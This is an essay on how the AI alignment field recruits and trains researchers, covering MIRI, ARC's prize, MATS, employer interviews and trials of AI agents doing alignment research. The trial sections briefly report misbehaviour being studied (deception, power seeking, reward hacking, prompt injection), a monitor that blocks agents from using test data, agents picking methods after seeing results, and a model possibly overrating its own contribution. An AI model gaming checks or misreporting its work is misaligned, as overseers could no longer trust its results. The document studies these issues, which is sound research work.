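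We can't conclude from MIRI's record that looking for exceptional people failed. MIRI judged itself by whether it was on course to solve alignment, and by that standard every other recruitment effort has failed too. Its research staff was also tiny for most of its history. Several explanations fit the record. MIRI may have had the right people but too little time, or the right people working on the wrong problems. It may never have found anyone exceptional, or it may have needed fifty such people instead of ten.

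The record looks better if you count people instead of theorems. Christiano later led some of the early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The institute deserves some credit for engaging him early, but he was a mathematically gifted student already reading about AI risk and would probably have entered the field without it.

### Hiring the very best

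If ability matters most, an obvious step is to try hiring the ablest mathematicians. People on LessWrong regularly propose Terence Tao, who won an Olympiad gold medal at thirteen and a Fields Medal at 31. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he wanted to work on AI safety. But everyone he had consulted told him that money can't persuade such people to work on problems that don't interest them, and he said this had already proved true of university professors. Yudkowsky's later argument against paying proven geniuses implies that Tao might not succeed even if he were interested.

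In 2025 Simon Skade asked on LessWrong which abilities relevant to alignment Tao might lack. This question is more useful than whether to offer Tao money. He might plausibly lack the ability to turn a vague worry into a precise problem without help from an established field, and researchers could look for that ability in people who are much easier to hire.

The closest thing to a trial involved Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years from 2022. His best-known project there was an invisible watermark for chatbot text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words generate a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible word, and the program picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p).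 Each word is still chosen with probability p, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have unusually high values of r, and anyone with the key can add these up to detect the watermark.

The idea is elegant, but it addresses cheating and propaganda more than what an AI system aims at. One French organiser of safety training thought Aaronson had chosen a problem that suited techniques he already knew, which is what John Wentworth accuses the rest of the field of doing. The organiser conceded that one man on leave from another field is too small a sample to draw conclusions from, although he also thought Aaronson had been among the most promising people to try.

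ILIAD, the conference Wentworth praised, was meant to gather theorists rather than hire them. The first one, held in Berkeley in late summer 2024, was free and had more than a hundred places. People applied to attend, and those who couldn't afford to come could get financial support. It covered agent foundations and several mathematical theories of how networks learn. The attendees had already chosen theory, so we can't infer from the conference what would happen if alignment recruited physicists at random.

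One of its organisers was uneasy about Wentworth's praise. He thought theory was neglected and possibly crucial, but he also admired sparse autoencoders and research on debate, and feared that dismissing everyone else's work would make theory harder to promote. A fellow theorist added that people who reject the mainstream approach should prove their point by doing better. Another researcher replied that theory had become so much rarer than experimental work that one more theorist would add more than one more experimenter. If she is right, the field should recruit theorists whether or not they are exceptional.

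### A prize that anyone could enter

Christiano's own organisation, ARC, took the opposite approach in early 2022 by holding a contest that anyone could enter, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge. Entrants described a way of training a system to answer questions honestly, and ARC's researchers looked for a case in which the training would instead produce a system that says whatever a person would believe. An entry could win without solving the problem, but it had to overcome the objections that ARC had already published.

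ARC received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 an honourable mention worth $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That comes to about $1,400 per proposal, not counting the time ARC's researchers spent reading them. Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, won $20,000 in the first round and later did alignment research at Anthropic. Some entrants already worked on alignment at DeepMind.

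ARC said the number and quality of the entries had surprised it, and that several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't thought of. This is some evidence that strong people can contribute new ideas on a hard theoretical problem within weeks if someone has explained it well, which ARC did in a report of more than a hundred pages. But nobody solved the problem. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how similar they would be. The entrants had all read the same report and tended to try the same next step, so the 197 proposals amounted to far fewer independent attempts.

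The prize also suited its organisers unusually well because they could usually find a flaw in a proposal without running an experiment. This gave a stranger with no job, computing power or reputation a fair chance. A prize for improving interpretability would have favoured people who already had access to large models.

### MATS

MATS began in late 2021 with a few trainees and a single mentor, Evan Hubinger. Its placements now last about three months and include a stipend and a computing budget. Anyone can apply, but mentors choose their own trainees, and in recent rounds fewer than one in ten applicants got in. Neel Nanda of DeepMind asks applicants to spend a dozen hours or more on a small interpretability project, so he can judge them on their research rather than their exam results. So although MATS doesn't require a medal or a doctorate, its trainees are mostly strong researchers by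 any ordinary standard.

MATS reports that by late 2025 it had trained about 450 people, who had contributed to well over a hundred papers. About 80 per cent of earlier trainees were working on AI safety. Around ten per cent had helped to start an organisation or research team, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which studies how networks develop during training. Kantamneni and Engels, who tested sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, were also trainees.

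No selective effort in this field has figures like these. But MATS chooses people who are already good at research and keen to work on safety, and many of them would have found safety jobs without it. This selection bias can make a useless programme look excellent. The table shows what the same result would mean under different assumptions for an imaginary programme that spends $30,000 on each of a hundred trainees, eighty of whom go on to work in safety.

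| Trainees who would have worked in safety anyway | Extra safety researchers | Cost of each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | $600,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $150,000 |
| 20 | 60 | $50,000 |

The programme's own records look identical in all three rows. Even the figures in the last column may be too high, because a trainee who gets one of the few jobs may keep out someone nearly as good. But they also leave out people who would have joined the field anyway and who became better researchers, or started two years sooner, because of the programme.

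Data on rejected applicants could help fill in the first column. If half of those who narrowly missed a place were working in safety three years later, most of the trainees would probably have been doing so even without the training.

### Brilliant students who didn't stay

The French organiser who criticised Aaronson's work had once believed in recruiting for raw intelligence. Around 2022 he held a "Von Neumann Symposium" on corrigibility, and invited Olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris, which has produced many Nobel laureates and Fields medallists for its size. He reported that it hadn't worked. The people who did well in the field over the following years were motivated, careful reasoners rather than the top students. They had usually read Yudkowsky's essays or belonged to the effective altruism movement, and were willing to publish their work online.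 In his experience, very high intelligence has little to do with good work over the long run. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in machine learning and AI safety, now scores applicants on several qualities.

This is the most direct evidence available about recruiting for ability alone, and it comes from someone who wanted the method to work. But he gave no figures, and his finding weakens the case for ability less than it seems to. When everyone in a group is very able, differences in ability within the group can't predict much. Suppose ability and the quality of later research have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, which is high for psychology. Among the most able one per cent, the correlation would fall to about 0.18. An organiser who met only such people would see brilliant ones fail and slightly less brilliant ones succeed, and could easily decide that ability hardly matters,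 even if the group as a whole did far better than people of average ability.

The organiser also anticipated the objection that his students were too young. A colleague added that the group had never tried to recruit doctoral students, and wondered whether it had been a mistake to attract people whose main strength was motivation, since they might saturate the field.

He also defined success differently from Wentworth. His short list of what had done most to reduce the risk from AI consisted of a proposed Californian law, a public statement about extinction, companies' safety commitments and demonstrations of deceptive models. None of these needs a mathematician of von Neumann's calibre. Someone who thinks only a theory of corrigibility will help would say that he recruited people for one kind of work and judged them on another.

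### A comparison that would settle more

A training programme could measure its effect with a lottery. It would admit its clear favourites as usual, fill the remaining places by drawing lots among applicants it could hardly tell apart, and follow winners and losers for five years. If 80 per cent of winners and 60 per cent of losers ended up in safety research, about eighty people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. MATS turns away far more people than that in every round. The losers would be no worse off than under the present system, in which somebody has to choose between such applicants almost arbitrarily.

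A funder could compare the two kinds of recruitment by giving equal sums to two recruiters. One would search for Olympiad medallists and outstanding mathematicians, and the other would take open applications and judge people on a trial project. Both groups of recruits would get similar mentors and salaries. After five years, judges would rate each person's best work without knowing who had recruited them. The judges would have to include people who think like Wentworth as well as people who think like the staff of Redwood or Anthropic, and they would need to agree beforehand on what to look for. Otherwise each side could favor the kind of work it already liked, and the result would depend on who the judges were.

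Rare achievements would still be hard to compare. If ten per cent of one group and five per cent of the other founded a useful organisation, the funder would need more than four hundred people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Founding a paradigm is much rarer, and even a large trial would probably not include anyone who did it. The trial could therefore show which method finds more good researchers per dollar, but not which is more likely to find the kind of exceptional researcher the first camp thinks the field needs.

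## Interviews with employers and applicants

A trial like that would take at least five years. It is quicker to ask the organisations that hire researchers what sort of people the field lacks. MATS has done so twice, mainly to decide whom it should train. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, published the first results in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other experts in the winter and spring of that year. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. Everyone spoke anonymously, and the report summarises the consensus without saying how many people held each view.

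In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He did all the interviews himself and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He also asked about governance jobs, but fewer of the interviewees could tell him about those.

MATS chose the organisations in the second study according to its own picture of the field. It also trains people for such organisations, and both reports end by asking for donations, so MATS has an interest in finding that training programmes matter. The 2024 study concentrated on research into current kinds of AI system, because most of the jobs and money were there. It therefore mainly covers the part of the field that John Wentworth accuses of working on easy problems.

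### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The 2024 study sorted people into three types. One is the connector, a conceptual thinker who links theory with experiments. Connectors can usually run experiments themselves, but they decide which ones are worth running based on a general view of how AI might go wrong. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. When Kidd asked Shlegeris how he would produce more people like himself, Shlegeris suggested having them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology.

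Iterators are experimenters who get results quickly and use each one to decide what to try next. MATS's main example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of projects. Beginners may work on something simply because they've heard it is useful, but experienced Iterators often develop good research taste and can predict how an experiment will turn out.

Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are at their best managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Kidd compares them to technical programme managers in software, who don't write much code but would struggle if they couldn't read it.

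MATS thinks Iterators are the easiest of the three to recognise and develop within the field. If two postdocs have spent equally long in academia and their papers are of the same quality, the one with many more papers is probably the better Iterator. Connectors are much harder to spot. They need years of reading and argument before they produce anything useful, and most interviewees thought only long conversations with several experts could identify a good one.

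The types describe what people do, not how able they are, so Connectors and Iterators don't correspond to the exceptional and strong researchers in this debate. MATS lists Chris Olah, who led much of the interpretability research described above, as an Iterator, so apparently someone can open up a new line of research mainly by doing experiments.

### What employers wanted in 2024

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
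|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| University groups | Iterators | Connectors |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Companies had long lists of experiments they had no time to run, and questions they had not yet turned into experiments. In the discussion of the report, one of its writers said that many interviewees had asked for something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. He thought each research programme could take on more than a hundred Iterators if it had enough managers and money.

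This is good evidence that employers find strong people useful, but not that any strong person would be suitable. Nearly every job at the big companies requires very good software skills, and MATS warned that many developers would be overwhelmed by code on that scale. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team also thought the report undervalued research engineers and managers. Manager was the team's most important open role at the time. The report's writer replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need a manager most urgently and still need far more Iterators than managers.

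Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, put a sharper objection to Kidd. A friend of his had said the field was training paralegals instead of lawyers. Paralegals help existing lawyers work faster, but a new field also needs people who can start a case. Kidd answered that an Iterator doesn't just carry out instructions. He had been one as a doctoral student in quantum physics, when he thought of new hypotheses within established theories and tested them. Neel Nanda's applicants have to do something similar in their trial projects.

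Haimes wasn't entirely satisfied, because one or two former MATS trainees he had worked with were technically skilled but weak at forming and testing hypotheses. Kidd conceded that selection sometimes goes wrong. He has spent years training strong researchers, but he agrees with the first camp that a few people matter far more than the rest. He expects relatively few people to produce most of MATS's impact, since research output is so unequal, though he still thinks the others are worth training.

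### Too few people to supervise

By late 2025, according to MATS, many talented juniors wanted to enter the field but organisations couldn't take them on. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision and can choose their own problems, which mostly means people who are already senior. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from someone they know, more than publications or interviews. A strong junior whom nobody knows has little chance. (Some of the larger organisations had spare capacity but couldn't get permission to add staff.)

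Suppose ten senior researchers can each supervise three juniors. They have room for thirty juniors, whether three hundred good people apply or six hundred. Doubling the number of applicants only cuts each one's chance from ten per cent to five. An eleventh senior researcher adds herself and three juniors to the field.

Employers do want strong people, as those who favor many strong researchers say, but sending them more strong beginners won't get more research done while nobody has time to supervise the newcomers. Those who favor a few exceptional researchers are right that a shortage of one kind of person limits everyone else's work. The people in short supply are experienced researchers who can teach and judge other people's projects, and they don't have to be geniuses like von Neumann. Asking only how gifted newcomers are leaves out experience, which seems to matter more to employers.

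Future supervisors also come from among the juniors. If a third of those thirty learn to supervise within four years and nobody leaves, there will be twenty supervisors with room for sixty juniors. An organisation that stops hiring juniors because it lacks supervisors will help to prolong the shortage. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years may accept that, but it is an odd policy for anyone who expects to need researchers for a decade.

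Other evidence fits this account. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about the risks from AI. BlueDot runs introductory courses and recommends its own in the piece, but its finding about independence agrees with Teichman's. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight organisations on 17 June. Only about four of these (six per cent) were open to people early in their careers, and 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. Those titles include directors and chiefs of staff, so the count isn't limited to research jobs. Organisations also fill some posts without advertising them.

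Training programmes keep growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and funders have published about hiring, expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is three or four times as many people as worked full time in technical AI safety in late 2025, though some fellows attend more than one programme and others will go into something else. Many of these fellowships admit fewer than three per cent of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled, so a shortage of places can't be the only reason they turn people away.

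If juniors can't get in, MATS trainees seem to be an exception, since MATS says that about 80 per cent of its earlier trainees now work on AI safety. The most likely explanation is that much of the selection happens before the job interview, when a programme chooses its trainees. A MATS placement then gives them what employers want most, a few months of work with someone whose opinion employers trust. Three months may not be long enough, though. Some employers told Teichman that they still couldn't tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

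*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that its evidence comes largely from Kidd and MATS. The shortage of supervisors is plausible, and employers outside MATS describe something similar. But nobody has measured how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise before the work suffers.

### Experienced people who can't get in

Moving into AI safety can be complicated even for people with long careers elsewhere, who ought to be welcome if seniority is so scarce. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and to seven people who ran AI safety organisations or recruited for them. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in technology, policy, law, operations and other fields. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

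One senior candidate went through eight stages, including eight hours of tests, over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. Seven candidates said they could no longer justify carrying on. Five had started building something of their own instead.

Several applicants suspected that employers were testing whether they belonged. Five people on the hiring side described questions about candidates' values where a good answer depended on going to the right events, taking part in the right programmes and knowing the right vocabulary. Someone who has managed engineers for twenty years may do badly on such questions and still be a good manager. One professional with about 15 years in digital products found that organisations couldn't think of a use for those skills.

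One employer complained of receiving 670 applications for a single post. Others found that AI-written applications matched the advertisement suspiciously well, and that some applicants couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs. At one organisation, people with impressive careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Another hiring manager regularly saw at least twenty candidates in a round who looked ready to start. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty for months than risk hiring the wrong person.

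To illustrate how much time applicants spend, the interviewers gave the example of 500 candidates who each put four hours into an application, for a total of 2,000 hours to fill one job. Even if only a tenth of the applications are serious, those applications take 200 hours.

Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring in the field, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Many weren't applying for research jobs, and a lawyer's difficulties are weak evidence about whether alignment needs more theorists. Fifteen years in another industry doesn't qualify anyone to supervise research on deceptive models. But senior researchers spend some of their time on ordinary management, which people from other industries can do.

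### Kidd's case for Amplifiers

Kidd makes a similar argument about Amplifiers, telling Haimes that training them was the easiest big improvement people trying to build the field could make. He said organisations of 10 to 30 people need Amplifiers more than any other type, and larger ones want them almost as much as they want Iterators. Yet there is no good training programme for Amplifiers, though there are many research fellowships.

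It is hard to find someone who can read a research paper, notice that a project is going wrong and talk to the person running it. Administrators are easier to find, and MATS hires only two or three per cent of the people who apply for its operations jobs. MATS's research managers have mostly come from academic research, data science, consulting or technology start-ups. Kidd thinks researchers who enjoy working with people often do this job well, including some who burned out on research, and he counts himself among them. He finds technical skill harder to pick up on the job than organisational skill, which gives former researchers an advantage.

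Low status may keep people out of operations and management. Haimes and Kidd both described people in the field whose faces fell when they heard that someone worked in operations. Someone with a physics doctorate who could be an unremarkable researcher or an excellent manager may choose research, where she is less useful, if her friends admire only research.

The 2024 interviews support Kidd's diagnosis better than his remedy. MATS wrote that Amplifiers were in good supply outside the field, that organisations often successfully hired those with little background in AI safety, and that special training might be unnecessary. It also found that too few were entering the field. The professionals interviewed in 2026 suggest that one reason is employers' trouble recognising people with the right skills. Better recruitment might therefore help as much as a new training programme, and sooner.

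An Amplifier also solves only part of the supervision problem. She can run meetings, settle disagreements and notice when someone is stuck, which frees a senior researcher to advise more juniors. But somebody still has to judge whether a hypothesis is worth testing, or even a team of eight with an excellent manager can spend a year on the wrong problem. MATS calls this kind of judgment, research taste, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

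### A forecast about Connectors

In 2024, few organisations wanted another Connector unless the person already had a strong record. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea, so it needs people to test that idea and has little use for someone with a rival one. By the end of 2025, employers still preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work.

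This gives the first camp some support, but the two reports define Connectors somewhat differently. In 2024 they were people who connect theory with experiments. In the later report, MATS describes them as people who "create entirely new research paradigms", which far fewer people can do. An employer who said that Connectors would matter more might have wanted someone who could create a new paradigm, or just someone with good ideas about what AI systems should work on next.

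Nobody has checked how well such forecasts turn out. When a reader asked whether MATS had tested its 2024 report against later events, MATS replied that it had not expressly done so. Its impression was that the three types still applied, but that demand was shifting towards people who combine the skills of a Connector and an Iterator, or towards Iterators with extremely good taste. It suggested looking again in two years. Interviewees in 2024 did not agree on how needs would change, so the majority view in 2025 is new, and employers could easily change their minds again.

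### What employers can't tell us

Employers know a lot about their own projects. If the head of a laboratory says she has forty experiments waiting and nobody to run them, she is probably right, but she is much less able to say whether those experiments will make AI safe. The field's organisations would have long lists of experiments and ask for Iterators whether or not Wentworth is right that most of the field is streetlighting, so the interviews can't settle his dispute with them.

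These interviews are especially uninformative about founders. One reader of the 2024 report said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, when it wants one and already has one. Someone who starts a new field doesn't fill a vacancy at an existing organisation. MATS deliberately said little about what new organisations would need, and the funders it interviewed preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new ones. That preference may be sensible, but it lowers the measured demand for Connectors.

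Kidd answers that people who run laboratories tell him they have more ideas than they can test. He asked those who consider all the existing ideas hopeless how they would recognize a good one, since their arguments seem general enough to rule out anything. Critics who reject an approach before anyone has tested it should say what evidence would change their minds. But the laboratories should do the same, since their successes on today's models may not carry over to far more capable ones.

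### Second-rate physicists

The most attractive defence of hiring many Iterators is an analogy with physics. When a reader worried that adding people to the same research would bring diminishing returns, one of the 2024 report's writers cited Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, who had described a time when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. The writer thought alignment was at a similar stage. The field was growing quickly, its ideas were immature and in conflict, and many people had already made useful contributions, so there was still a lot of unglamorous work to do.

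He placed Dirac's remark just after relativity, but Dirac was talking about quantum mechanics. According to the quotation site Quotewise, Dirac was praising Werner Heisenberg, who had found the right way to handle many measurements of the light that atoms give off. Dirac had worked on the same problem and failed. He said Heisenberg's success began a golden age in which, for a few years, it was "easy for any second rate student to do first rate work". In lectures in New Zealand in the 1970s, quoted in *quote Dirac*, Dirac called the work of those years a game in which anyone who solved one of the little problems could write a paper about it. He added that by the 1970s even first-rate physicists found it hard to do second-rate work.

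*One Hundred Years of Quantum Physics* describes a "scientific gold rush" that followed the creation of quantum mechanics. When Heisenberg made his breakthrough in 1925, he was 24 and Dirac was 23, and the foundations were essentially complete by 1928. Second-rate physicists did so well because a few exceptional ones had just given them a theory and a long list of problems it could solve. If alignment has no paradigm yet, as many of its researchers say, the comparison suggests that its golden age hasn't started and that somebody has to begin it.

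Some parts of the field may be further along than others. "Toy Models of Superposition" led to a small burst of interpretability research. Nobody has yet given the theory of corrigibility a method that other researchers can build on, as Heisenberg did for quantum mechanics.

Even before 1925, though, Heisenberg relied on measurements of atomic light that other people had spent years collecting. Few of those people became famous, and they could not have known which theory their measurements would eventually support.

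## Trials in which AI systems do the research

Many employers expect AI to take over work like collecting measurements year after year. By 2026, researchers could test part of that expectation on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and work for hours or days without step-by-step direction. In one large trial, agents found better fixes for misbehaving chatbots than experienced safety researchers had proposed. In another, agents did all the engineering for two research papers, but the expert graders rejected both.

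### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten familiar kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. Public tests exist for all ten. The agents had to retrain small models to do better on these tests without getting worse at other things.

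Four agents began by surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted the code to a monitoring program, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. Each approved method was used to retrain a model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the retrained model and posted the result on a leaderboard, which all five agents could study before trying again.

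Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raises a model's test score from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, closes half the gap to 100 per cent. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero overall, so an agent couldn't win by neglecting a test. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

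For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### The ideas of 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea and was paid $150 an hour. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

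On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the researchers 20 per cent. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a result, so they couldn't improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. People contributed only about four ideas per failure, so the agents would have had a large advantage even if their ideas were no better. If all the ideas came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four.

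Cheap repetition is still a practical advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the processors, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

A second comparison tests the value of strong researchers more directly. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so one more suggestion from an experienced person gave the agents no measurable benefit. The agents did seem to need published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though they tried this only once.

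The agents' attempts were also much alike. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. That works well for raising a score, but making 150 similar attempts is a poor way to find a new idea. The entries to ARC's prize were also too similar to one another.

These researchers were probably strong rather than exceptional, and Chen and colleagues say the group may not represent the best in the field. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure.

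An earlier trial had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two people working for a week recovered about 23 per cent of the performance lost to weak supervision, while the agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

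### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 problems that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, rented processors and web access. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

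On a scale from one to six, the personas paper got a two and the other paper got a one. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. He also objected that the training dataset was small, the personality traits looked hand-picked, and one measure was possibly circular. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the other paper, objected that its agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. He also found no original contribution. Both graders complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered.

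According to the records of the two runs, the personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave them up when the tests failed, and ended with something weaker. They stopped with more than half their credit unspent. Automated reviewers kept finding serious faults, including many that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

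The agents' engineering was much better. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers, though both exceeded the page limit. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

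Africa and Nguyen were also impressed by the literature reviews, and said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. So the agents could come up with the ideas a strong researcher starts from, but they lacked the judgment to test those ideas properly, to notice that a negative result meant little, and to start again when an approach had failed. A good doctoral student is supposed to learn these parts of research taste.

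Two papers are a very small sample. The graders co-authored the study, had answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failings. Kirgis and colleagues plan further trials with newer models, which may do better.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on how much of their own research is done by AI. Both companies sell the models they are measuring, and no outsider has access to the underlying records.

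OpenAI reported in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

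OpenAI also found that fewer of its researchers were asking colleagues for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Strong engineers used to provide this kind of help.

Anthropic's index, published the same month, measures how far Claude has automated the company's AI research and development. The scale, explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from zero (no AI involved) to five (no human involved). At level three, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level four, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than one per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level three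 or above, and none was at level five.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's level of contribution. If Claude overrates its own contribution, both steps could contain the same error.

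Even if the figure of 26 per cent were accurate, it wouldn't measure how much faster research goes. If that work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by about 35 per cent. The speed-up could be larger, because AI helps with most of the rest too, or smaller, if people then wait for computing power. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated from this increase that each researcher's effective output had still more than doubled. His estimate assumes that the code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate.

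Staff opinion is weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the sample size and questions of its staff survey, adding that people are poor at judging such things.

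Most of this research isn't about safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about six per cent of the computing power for AI research at Anthropic, and about 12 per cent of the computing power used by AI-driven research. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Safety research also tends to need less computing power, so its share of people's time may be higher.

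### Measuring research taste

Anthropic has tried to measure one part of research taste, the choice of what to do next. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude on open-ended problems when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various models saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

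The researcher had made a poor choice at each of these moments, which made it easier for the models to suggest something better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers chose poorly at one moment in five, a model with these two success rates would beat their choices about 29 per cent of the time overall. It would be useful for a second opinion, but letting it make every decision would be a mistake. Nobody carried out the suggested steps, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

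This test compares models with people and can't show how much people differ from each other. The trial by Chen and colleagues did score its 30 human ideas on a common system, but 28 people supplied them, so almost everyone contributed just one, and a low score could mean either poor taste or bad luck. Separating the two would require many choices from each person. Fifty researchers of varying reputation could each say what they would do next at each of Anthropic's 256 moments. If the most admired researchers chose only slightly better than the others, exceptional taste would look less important than people in this debate suppose.

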